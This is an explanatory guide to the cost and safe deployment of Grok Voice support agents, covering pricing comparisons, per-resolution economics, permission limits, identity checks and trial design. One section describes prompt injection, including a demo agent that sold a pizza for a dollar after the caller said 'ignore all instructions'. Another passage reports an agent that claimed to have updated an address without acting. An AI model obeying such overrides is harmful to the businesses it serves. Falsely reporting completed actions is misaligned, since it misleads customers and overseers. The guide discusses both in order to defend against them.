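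### Why per-minute and per-token prices are hard to compare

OpenAI sells its voice models in two ways. GPT-Live-1 is listed at $0.05 a minute, the same as Grok's original price, but this covers only the voice layer. OpenAI charges separately, by the token, for the second model that handles reasoning and tool calls. As with Grok, the customer also pays for silence and for the time the second model takes to work.

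OpenAI charges for GPT-Realtime-2.1 by the token, not by the minute. The price is $32 per million tokens of audio that the model receives and $64 per million that it produces. OpenAI's cost guide counts 10 tokens for each second of the caller's speech and 20 for each second of the agent's. The whole conversation goes back to the model every time it replies, so later replies cost more than earlier ones.

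Suppose a six-minute call has 18 exchanges, and in each one the caller and the agent both speak for ten seconds. Leaving out text, the audio would cost:

| Audio | Tokens | Cost if all repeats come from the cache | Cost if none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's speech, first time | 1,800 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Agent's speech | 3,600 | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| Earlier conversation, sent again | 45,900 | $0.02 | $1.47 |
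| **Total** | | **$0.31** | **$1.76** |

The cache stores material that the model has already processed, and cached audio costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $32. Grok's $0.48 falls between the two totals, so a buyer can't tell from the price lists which model is cheaper. OpenAI applies caching automatically but doesn't guarantee it, and a developer who edits earlier parts of the conversation loses some of the discount.

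Doubling the length of a call would roughly quadruple the tokens re-sent to the model. But GPT-Realtime's speech detector filters out silence, so two minutes on hold would normally cost nothing. Per-token pricing therefore suits calls with long waits, while a flat rate is safer for calls with many turns.

Two models with the same token prices can differ greatly in cost. GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Realtime-2.1 have the same audio rates, but Artificial Analysis puts GPT-Realtime-2 at $4.14 per hour of input audio and GPT-Realtime-2.1 at $10.75, both on their high reasoning settings. Longer answers or less caching could explain the gap. Turning the reasoning down doesn't make GPT-Realtime-2.1 cheaper, as it costs $11.31 per hour on its minimal setting.

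For GPT-Live-1, the price depends heavily on the second model. Telnyx, which sells phone service and voice agents, bases its own estimates on about 6,000 tokens of input a minute and 500 of output. At that rate, GPT-Live-1 would cost:

- **With GPT-6 Luna:** about $0.05 a minute, because this small model adds less than a tenth of a cent.
- **With GPT-6 Astra:** about $0.08 a minute if all the input comes from the cache, or $0.135 if none does.

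OpenAI suggests Luna for high-volume tasks such as scheduling and order updates, and Astra for complex customer issues. A business with simple calls could therefore pay less for GPT-Live-1 with Luna than for Grok, but the benchmark scores for GPT-Live-1 with Astra wouldn't apply.

### Cost figures from the benchmark

Riley reports that completing one task in Artificial Analysis' run of Big Bench Audio, the set of spoken puzzles, cost about 2.5 cents with Grok Voice 3.0, 3 cents with GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 cents with GPT-Realtime-2.1. In August, Artificial Analysis put the hourly cost at $4.80 for Grok Voice 2.0 and $10.75 for GPT-Realtime-2.1 on its high setting.

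The hourly and per-task costs are probably the same measurements in different units. If you multiply each model's hourly cost by 18 or 19 seconds, you get roughly its cost per task. The per-task costs therefore aren't independent evidence that Grok is cheaper.

The puzzles are also a poor guide to the cost of long calls. Each is a single short question, so there is no earlier conversation to send back to the model. A support agent may also need pages of instructions and dozens of tool definitions, which add text tokens to every reply. The puzzles have no hold time either, which Grok would charge for and GPT-Realtime wouldn't.

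Grok's figure may also be slightly too low. It equals the $4.80 list price exactly, even though Artificial Analysis describes it as the cost per hour of *input* audio. If SpaceXSI also charged for the time Grok spent answering, an hour of input audio would cost more than that. Other flat-rate models have similarly round figures, so Artificial Analysis may be using their list prices.

### Which rivals Grok undercuts

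Artificial Analysis' hourly costs are still the best available basis for comparing the models. These are its December figures, converted to the cost of a six-minute call:

| Model | Cost per hour | Six-minute call | τ-Voice, as listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (high) | $10.75 | $1.08 | 45.7% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | $5.83 | $0.58 | 74.5% |
| **Grok Voice 3.0** | **$4.80** | **$0.48** | **71.6%** |
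| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | $4.47 | $0.45 | 59.3% |
| Phonic 1.1 | $4.20 | $0.42 | 82.8% |
| Gemini 4 Live | $4.15 | $0.42 | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | $3.50 | $0.35 | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | $1.50 | $0.15 | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.84 | $0.08 | 30.1% |

Grok costs less than GPT-Realtime-2.1 and GPT-Live-1 with Astra, but more than every Google model in the table, including the extended-thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live, which SpaceXSI chose for its launch table. The claim to undercut "other frontier models" was wrong on launch day, unless Google has cut that model's price since October.

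The launch claim is weaker now, because Phonic 1.1 and Gemini 4 Live both cost less than Grok and score higher on τ-Voice. Gemini 4 Live doesn't show that the claim was wrong at launch, though, because Google didn't announce it until 2 December (Li and Crew, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, 2026).

Much cheaper speech models exist, but they handle complex calls badly. In August, Google listed Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at $0.005 per minute of audio input and $0.018 per minute of audio output. At those prices, a six-minute call would cost about $0.08 if the agent talked for half of it. Artificial Analysis' hourly cost implies nearly twice as much, another sign that list prices don't cover the full cost. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live solved only about a quarter of the τ-Voice tasks.

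A cascade can also be cheaper than Grok. LiveKit's *Estimate costs for AI voice and video agents* gives this example:

| Part of the cascade | Cost per minute |
|---|---|
| Speech-to-text | $0.0075 |
| Language model | $0.0014 |
| Text-to-speech | $0.0090 |
| Phone connection | $0.0100 |
| Running the agent | $0.0100 |
| Monitoring | $0.0100 |
| **Total** | **$0.0479** |

A six-minute call would cost about $0.29, compared with $0.54 for Grok with a SpaceXSI phone number. This example uses a very cheap language model, and a weak model could cancel out the saving by failing more calls. But the cascade could still cost less than Grok with a better model. With GPT-6.1 Sol, at Telnyx's token counts and without caching, the total would be about $0.064 a minute, or $0.38 for six minutes.

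Some cascades are cheaper than Grok, but ElevenLabs Agents, which uses a cascade by default, costs about the same. Kharisma calculates its price at almost exactly $0.08 a minute on every paid plan. That default setup completed 90.5% of the tasks in the August Arena, compared with 94.7% for Grok Voice 2.0. ElevenLabs sells minutes in monthly packages that expire, so Grok would suit a business whose call volume varies a lot.

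### What a resolved call costs

The price of a call matters less than the cost of dealing with the customer's problem. If Grok resolves 70% of six-minute calls, the rate SpaceXSI reports for Starlink, the model time per resolved call is:

$0.48 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $0.69

The other 30% go to staff. If H is what it costs to have a person handle one of those calls, the average cost per customer is:

$0.48 + 0.3H

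A business should work out H from its own wages, overheads and call lengths. It shouldn't simply use its current average cost per call, because the calls Grok can't resolve are likely to be harder and longer than average.

Without Grok, every call would cost roughly H, so on these assumptions Grok saves money when H is more than $0.69. That threshold is low, so even a mediocre agent can appear to save money. But the formula leaves out the cost of setting up the agent, correcting its mistakes and losing customers who dislike it.

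A lower resolution rate raises the cost quickly. So do repeat calls. Suppose Grok seems to resolve 70 of 100 calls, but ten of those customers call back about the same problem, speak to Grok again and then reach a person. Grok has answered 110 calls and solved 60 problems, and staff have handled 40. The table uses staff costs of $5 and $10 purely as examples:

| Scenario | Model time per problem Grok solves | Average cost per customer | If H is $5 | If H is $10 |
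|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% resolved, no repeat calls | $0.69 | $0.48 + 0.3H | $1.98 | $3.48 |
| 70% at first, but 10% call back | $0.88 | $0.53 + 0.4H | $2.53 | $4.53 |
| 50% resolved, no repeat calls | $0.96 | $0.48 + 0.5H | $2.98 | $5.48 |

In every row, staff account for most of the cost. With H at $5, halving Grok's price would save $0.24 per customer, about as much as resolving five more calls in every 100. The ten repeat calls in the second row cost more than twice as much as halving the price would save.

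### When a dearer model is cheaper overall

A dearer model pays for itself if the staff time it saves is worth more than its extra cost. If it costs d dollars more per call and resolves an additional share g of the calls, it is cheaper overall when:

g × H > d

The table shows how many percentage points more the dearer model would have to resolve on six-minute calls:

| Dearer model | Cheaper model | Extra cost per call | If H is $5 | If H is $10 |
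|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | Grok Voice 3.0 | $0.10 | 2 points | 1 point |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (high) | Grok Voice 3.0 | $0.60 | 12 points | 6 points |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.40 | 8 points | 4 points |

GPT-Live-1 could be worth its higher price on complex support calls. Its 2.9-point lead over Grok on τ-Voice would justify the extra cost at either staff cost, if that lead is real and carries over to the business's own calls. Grok is cheaper and more successful on simple bookings and orders. GPT-Realtime-2.1 is hard to justify because it costs more than twice as much as Grok and did worse on both kinds of task.

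The choice between Grok and Gemini 3.8 Live also depends on the type of call. Their task success rates in the Arena are almost identical, so a restaurant taking orders would save about $0.40 a call with Gemini. On τ-Voice, Grok's success rate was 41.5 percentage points higher. If even a fifth of that advantage held on a real support line, Grok would be cheaper at both staff costs.

These comparisons hold only if the models take equally long to handle a call. On τ-Multilingual, calls with Grok Voice 1.0 took about twice as long as calls with its rivals. At today's rate, its average call of 24.7 minutes would cost $1.98. The slowest rival averaged 14.2 minutes, so its calls would cost no more even at nearly $0.14 a minute. Version 3.0 may be much quicker, but a buyer should time whole calls before relying on the price per minute.

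OpenAI's cost guide also says that using a larger second model behind GPT-Live-1 can reduce the total cost if it finishes sooner, while a cheaper one can raise it by repeating tool calls or failing. The guide recommends comparing the cost per successful task, including the cost of failed attempts and retries.

### Products that charge per resolution

Some vendors charge only when their agent resolves a problem. SpaceXSI, which competes with traditional AI support tools, says they cost "a flat $1 to $4 per resolution". The figure comes from a post about written support tickets, so prices for phone products may differ.

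If the range is right, Grok's $0.69 per resolved call is cheaper. With the extras in Kharisma's example, it would be $0.81. The advantage depends on short calls and a good resolution rate, because the business pays Grok for failures too:

- **Resolution rate:** on six-minute calls, Grok's model time reaches $1 per resolved call if it resolves only 48% of them, and $4 if it resolves only 12%.
- **Call length:** at a 70% resolution rate, Grok reaches $1 per resolved call when calls average 8.75 minutes, and $4 when they average 35 minutes.

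A business that doesn't yet know its resolution rate may prefer to pay per resolution, since the vendor bears the cost of the AI's failed calls. The business still pays its own staff to handle those calls, so a product that costs $1 per resolution and resolves 50% of calls can be more expensive than one that costs $2 and resolves 70%. If H is $5, the first would cost $3.00 per customer and the second $2.90.

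The contract also has to define what counts as a resolution, or the business may pay for a caller who gave up and pay again when she calls back. Other pricing units can cause similar problems. Kharisma describes a money-transfer company that rejected a price per interaction because its tickets took about four exchanges each, and it would have been charged for every one.

SpaceXSI says its own support team has resolved tickets with Grok Bot for as little as $0.20 to $0.30. That is its best result, not its average, and it may not last. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that Musk called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue. A business planning several years ahead should allow for higher prices, especially since the price of Grok's voice model has already risen 60% once.

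## Choosing which calls to hand over and running a trial

A business can start Grok on calls where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, and leave the rest with staff until a trial supports handing over more.

### What SpaceXSI wants businesses to use it for

When Grok Voice 1.0 came out, xAI named customer support, phone sales, appointment booking and restaurant reservations as uses, and recommended the model for long calls with many steps and tools. By then xAI had also put templates for healthcare, real estate and concierge lines in its developer console.

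Companies with developers can build on the API. Others can use the no-code service described in xAI's *Introducing the Voice Agent Builder*. The user describes in plain language how calls should go, attaches documents and tools, and has a working agent to demonstrate in about two minutes, though deciding what the agent may do takes much longer. The agent can book an appointment in Google Calendar, and it can check an order or issue a refund through the business's own systems. Staff get notifications during a call and can step in. Afterwards they can play the recording and see which tools the agent used.

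Starlink lets its agent check identity, diagnose hardware, issue refunds and ship replacements, according to 杨. The agent also collects personal details to open new accounts and take orders, Tech Newsday reported in April.

Tesla's in-car assistant is a poor guide to choosing which support calls to hand over or how to run a trial, because drivers use it to check calendars or answer email through apps they have connected themselves. A support agent talks to strangers who may not be who they say they are, and it can spend the company's money.

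Coverage of the launch names no outside company that runs its support line on Grok Voice. Riley gives only Tesla and Starlink as examples of live use, and xAI's customer stories about Vapi and Gopuff don't concern support lines. A new customer therefore has to work out its own permissions instead of copying another firm's.

### Sorting calls by what can go wrong

For each type of call, a business can ask:

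1. Can we check afterwards whether the agent got it right?
2. What would the worst likely mistake cost, and who would bear it?
3. Can we undo the mistake before it does harm?

The agent can act alone if the business can easily check the result and any mistake would cost little and be reversible. If a mistake could be expensive, a person should approve anything above a set limit. If a mistake could be serious and hard to reverse, the agent should only take details and pass the call on, however well it does in tests.

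Here is how four Starlink-style calls come out:

| Call | Can the business check it? | Worst likely mistake | Can it undo the mistake? | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there an outage?" | Yes, against network records | The customer waits for a repair that nobody has started | Yes, with a follow-up message | Grok |
| Replacement dish | Partly, because the fault may lie elsewhere | The dish goes to a thief or replaces one that worked | Easily before it ships, with difficulty afterwards | Grok, within strict limits |
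| Refund | Yes, against the bill and the refund policy | Money goes to someone who isn't owed it | Sometimes, by charging the customer again | Grok up to a cap, then a person |
| Change of account owner | Only by contacting the current owner | A thief takes over the account | Often too late | A person |

A customer's request can change during a call. Someone who calls with a question and learns that there is an outage may ask for a refund, and xAI suggests a line for offering such a customer a credit. The agent then needs the refund rules. Permissions should therefore depend on what the agent is about to do, not on why the customer called.

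The next table turns the sorting into settings. The figures are examples, and each business should choose its own:

| Call | Tools | Spending limit | Confirmation | Hand over to a person when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage question | Outage map, read only | $0 | None | The map shows no outage and basic checks don't help |
| Replacement dish | Account lookup, diagnostics, replacement order | One dish of the same model per account per year | The caller hears the model, address and any charge, then agrees | Diagnostics are unclear, or the address is new |
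| Refund | Bill lookup, refund to the original payment method | $50 per account per month, and $2,000 a day across all calls | The caller hears the amount and the reason, then agrees | The refund would exceed either limit, or the caller disputes the amount |
| Change of account owner | Opening a case, call transfer | $0 | Staff get approval from the current owner | The caller makes the request |

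If 2% of refunds went to people who weren't owed them, a $50 cap would keep the average loss to $1 per refund at most. That may be much less than the cost of having staff handle every refund. But a fraudster who finds a trick can repeat it with other accounts, so the cap on each account isn't enough. The daily limit would stop such an attack after 40 refunds of $50.

The address rule will annoy some honest customers. The Starlink customer who moved in March and corrected her address during the call would have to wait for a human agent, because a thief would give the same explanation. A business could let her confirm the new address in its app instead.

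All four calls also need a way to handle emergencies. xAI recommends that if a caller mentions self-harm, abuse or a medical emergency, the agent respond with empathy, direct the caller to emergency services or a crisis line, and transfer the call to a person.

A transfer can fail if nobody picks up. SpaceXSI's phone interface reports to the business's software whether the other end answered, so it can offer a callback if not. The agent should also pass on the account, the problem and what it has already tried, so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

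### Keeping limits out of the prompt

A caller may be able to persuade the agent to ignore an instruction such as "never refund more than $50", which is called prompt injection. *Configure input guardrails for an OpenShift AI voice agent* (Hepburn, 2026) describes a demonstration agent that sold a pizza for one dollar after the customer told it to "ignore all instructions". That agent ran on Red Hat's software, not on Grok, but any agent that takes instructions in ordinary language could have a similar weakness.

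xAI suggests putting unbreakable rules in a section headed "CRITICAL INSTRUCTIONS", which the model treats as its highest priority. That should help, but the business's own software should still enforce the limits. OpenAI takes the same line with GPT-Live, where the customer's application is responsible for permissions and confirmations.

With Grok, the type of tool determines where the business can put that check. When the agent calls a custom function, the business's code runs it and can reject the call. Grok can also use tools on an outside server through MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to other systems. SpaceXSI's servers make those requests automatically, so the MCP server has to apply the limits. xAI lets developers list the tools an agent may use on such a server. Without a list, the agent gets all of them, and a server built for employees might offer far more than a phone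 agent should have.

A function's design can also reduce the risk. A refund function that accepts any amount depends on the agent to choose the right one. A safer version accepts only the bill number and a reason, and the billing system works out what the customer is owed. The agent could still pick the wrong bill, but it couldn't make up the amount.

The software also has to stop the agent from saying it has done something it hasn't. OpenAI advises developers to have GPT-Live wait for a result before it confirms a booking or reports that an action is complete. The same rule suits Grok, given the τ-Voice call in which an agent said it had updated an address but had made no tool call. After each call, a simple program can compare the actions the agent promised with those in the log and flag any mismatch.

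Consent is harder to enforce in code, because the model decides whether the caller said yes. An "ok" spoken over the agent may only mean "I'm listening". For small refunds, staff can check a sample of recordings. For anything expensive, the business can send the customer a link that shows the exact action and wait for approval.

### Checking who is calling

The sample instructions in xAI's prompting guide set a low standard for identity checks, accepting any email address or phone number that matches an account. A match doesn't show that the caller owns the account, because many people know a neighbor's phone number or an ex-partner's email address.

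In April, Starlink also stopped requiring callers to verify a phone number linked to their account before getting help, according to Tech Newsday. This is sensible for outage questions and new orders. The agent can still check a caller's identity before it accesses an account, but SpaceXSI hasn't published what that check involves.

Honest callers can also end up in a stranger's account if the agent mishears one letter of a surname or one digit of a number. The agent should therefore match at least two details. It should also ask the caller to state the address, because reading it out would reveal it to whoever is on the line.

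A familiar voice is weak evidence of a caller's identity. In June, xAI offered to clone a voice from less than a minute of natural speech. The company requires a spoken passphrase and checks that the speaker matches the recording, which should make it hard to clone someone without their help. But a fraudster could use another company's tool, and many people have a minute of speech online. A business that uses voice matching should treat it as one clue among several.

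For a replacement or a refund, the agent can send a one-time code to the phone number or email address already on file, but it shouldn't use contact details the caller has just given. A fraudster can still get the code by phoning the real customer, posing as the company and asking her to read it aloud. A request in the company's app is safer if it shows what the customer is approving, such as "Send a new dish to 14 Mill Road".

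Before changing an account's owner, staff should contact the current owner using the contact details already on file, then wait a day or two to give the owner time to object. If the owner has died or lost access to the account, a person rather than a voice agent has to check documents.

The caller may also be an AI. Brent's *Grok Customer Support* offers a bot that uses Grok Voice to phone support lines for its user. Its instructions require it to disclose that it is an AI calling with the user's authorization, and not to impersonate the user. Other bots may conceal that they are AI or impersonate the customer. A business can answer an AI caller's general questions, but it should ask the account holder directly to approve any change.

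### Telling callers about the AI and the recording

Disclosure rules depend on where the caller is. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk directly with people to make sure those people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. A business that offers a voice agent under its own name may count as the provider.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind for calls that customers make to a company, but some states have their own. Utah, for instance, requires a business to disclose that it is using AI if a consumer clearly asks. For calls that the company makes, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so a business generally needs prior consent before an AI agent phones someone. This could affect a business that wants Grok to handle callbacks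 or follow up sales leads.

US federal law allows recording if one party to the call consents, but California and about ten other states generally require everyone's consent. In the EU, data protection law requires the business to have a legal basis for recording and to tell callers why it records them. The Voice Agent Builder records every call, so its users need to account for these rules. State laws change often, so a lawyer should check the opening script before launch.

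The simplest policy is to meet the strictest likely standard on every call. In its pre-launch checklist, Future AGI, which sells testing tools for AI agents, recommends that the agent identify itself as an AI at the start of the call, with an internal limit of ten seconds, and announce the recording before the caller gives any sensitive information. These are a vendor's suggestions, not legal requirements. Future AGI also recommends checking the disclosure in the audio as well as the transcript, which is sensible because the transcript may include a sentence the caller never heard.

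Businesses shouldn't let the model word the recording notice. xAI's "force message" command speaks a fixed sentence without involving the model. If the business blocks interruptions, the agent will miss any objection made during the notice, so it should ask for consent afterwards and wait for an answer. A caller who refuses needs another option, such as a person on an unrecorded line.

### Starting with drafts

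SpaceXSI introduced AI cautiously on its own help desk. It connected Grok Bot to its ticketing and issue-tracking systems and had it act as though it were responsible for the tickets. At first the bot could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve any action that would change something. This let staff see whether the bot understood the problem and proposed the right next step before it affected any customers.

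As the results became more reliable, the company added traces, which record each step the bot takes, and evaluations, which test its work. When something went wrong, staff could see where and correct it.

By October, the bot was handling customer-facing communication. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes a related bot that closed 204 tickets in about ten minutes after an incident, with a support engineer approving the batch. The engineer would have had about three seconds to check each ticket in that time, so human approval of a batch may mean checking the list and the reply, not every case.

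A phone agent can't draft an answer and wait an hour for approval, so a business has to adapt the stages:

1. **Drafts only.** Staff play difficult customers in test calls, using old cases with the personal details removed. Grok proposes what it would do, and the software saves the proposal without carrying it out. An experienced employee marks each one right or wrong.
2. **Live calls with approval.** Grok answers real callers and looks things up by itself. A person approves each refund or replacement, either while the caller waits or soon afterwards. In the second case, Grok must say that the request is awaiting approval, not that it is done.
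3. **Limited freedom.** Grok carries out small, reversible actions within the limits. Staff review every large or unusual action and a random sample of the rest.

The business should decide in advance what results will move the agent to the next stage. If staff approve 300 proposed refunds in a row and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. This estimate uses a rule of thumb: when no errors are found, three divided by the number of cases gives the approximate upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That rate is probably good enough for refunds capped at $50, but for changes of account owner, one takeover in every 100 requests would be a disaster.

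This works only if employees read each proposal before approving it. An employee who sees 100 correct proposals may stop reading them, so the business can include a few deliberately wrong ones to check whether the employee catches them.

### Designing the trial

Once the agent is stable, a randomized trial can show whether it serves callers as well as the current service does. The business needs to know roughly what a call is about before assigning the caller to a group, so everyone should hear the same opening question or menu. Software then sends eligible callers at random to Grok or to staff. Comparing this month's Grok calls with last month's staff calls would give much weaker evidence, because an outage or a price rise could change the mix of problems between the two months.

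The software should assign each customer, rather than each call, to a group. If a customer calls again during the trial, she should go back to the same group, and the second call should count as part of her first problem. Customers who hang up on hearing an AI or demand a person should still be counted in the Grok group. Leaving them out would make Grok look better, since the remaining callers would be those willing to talk to it.

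Before the first call, the business should write down:

- **The main outcome.** For example, a problem counts as resolved if the records are correct and the customer doesn't contact the company about it again within seven days, by phone or any other channel.
- **How transfers count.** If Grok passes a call to a person who solves the problem, the customer is satisfied but the company has paid twice. The trial should count that as resolved and record the staff time separately.
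- **The other outcomes.** These might include wrong refunds, early hang-ups, customer satisfaction, the length of the whole call and the total cost.
- **When to stop early.** A privacy breach or a run of wrong refunds should end the trial at once. A promising first week shouldn't, because checking repeatedly and stopping at a good moment makes a lucky result more likely.

Someone has to judge whether a second call is about the same problem, and that person shouldn't know which group the customer was in.

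The number of callers depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose the business wants to tell a resolution rate of 70% from one of 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,372

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in the second bracket measure how much chance affects each group's result. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences need far more callers:

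| Resolution rates to tell apart | Callers in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | About 350 |
| 70% and 65% | About 1,400 |
| 70% and 68% | About 8,400 |

A line with 200 eligible customers a day would need 14 days to fill two groups of 1,400, plus a week to count the last repeat calls. A small business with 20 a day would need 20 weeks, and by then SpaceXSI might have released another model. A business that size would do better to look for a large difference and have staff review every call.

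A company that wants to save money may not need Grok to beat its staff. It could decide beforehand to accept a resolution rate up to five percentage points lower. If Grok and the staff both really resolve 70% of problems, the trial would need about 1,300 callers in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a bigger drop. A trial that is too small will usually find no significant difference, so that result alone doesn't show that the drop is acceptable.

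Trials of this size provide little evidence about rare disasters. If none of 1,400 Grok callers suffered an account takeover, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 470. This is another reason to have human agents handle changes of owner, even after a successful trial.

### When the model changes

Businesses that use the alias grok-voice-latest don't control when their agent's model changes. The alias switched to Grok Voice 2.0 on 5 August, which raised their price by 60%. *xAI Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to xAI's documentation, first lists 2.0 as available on 29 July, so these businesses apparently had only about a week to test it before the switch.

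In October there was even less time, since Riley reported on launch day that alias users were already on Grok Voice 3.0. If the switch had happened halfway through a trial, the Grok group would have contained two models, so the result wouldn't have described either.

To keep the software on one version, a developer replaces "grok-voice-latest" with "grok-voice-3.0" in the address the software uses to connect. This may not work for calls that go directly to SpaceXSI over SIP, the internet phone protocol. According to xAI's API reference, the system ignores the model setting on those calls, and the general default is grok-voice-latest. A phone line could therefore use the latest model even though its code names a specific version. The business should ask SpaceXSI how to set the version for incoming calls. Alternatively, it can receive calls on its own phone system and stream the audio to the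 model over a direct connection, where the setting does apply.

When someone edits an agent stored in xAI's Agent Builder, every new session that loads it gets the new version. During a trial, the business should freeze the instructions, tools, documents and silence setting along with the model, and keep a dated copy of them.

A fixed version may only delay the switch, as the quick deprecation of 2.0 showed. A business should therefore have its tests ready before the next release:

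1. Keep a set of test calls that covers each permitted action, callers with different accents, and people trying to get round the limits.
2. Run each call at least five times on the old model and the new one, with the same instructions.
3. Compare wrong actions first, then resolution, the length of whole calls and their cost.
4. If the new model passes, send it a random 5–10% of callers for a week or two.
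5. Move the rest, and keep the old version available for as long as SpaceXSI offers it.

If the new model fails and the old one is about to be retired, the business needs somewhere else to send its calls. xAI's interface is largely compatible with OpenAI's Realtime API, which should make it easier to keep an OpenAI model as a backup. But the mandatory recording notice is SpaceXSI's own addition, so the backup would need another way to play it.
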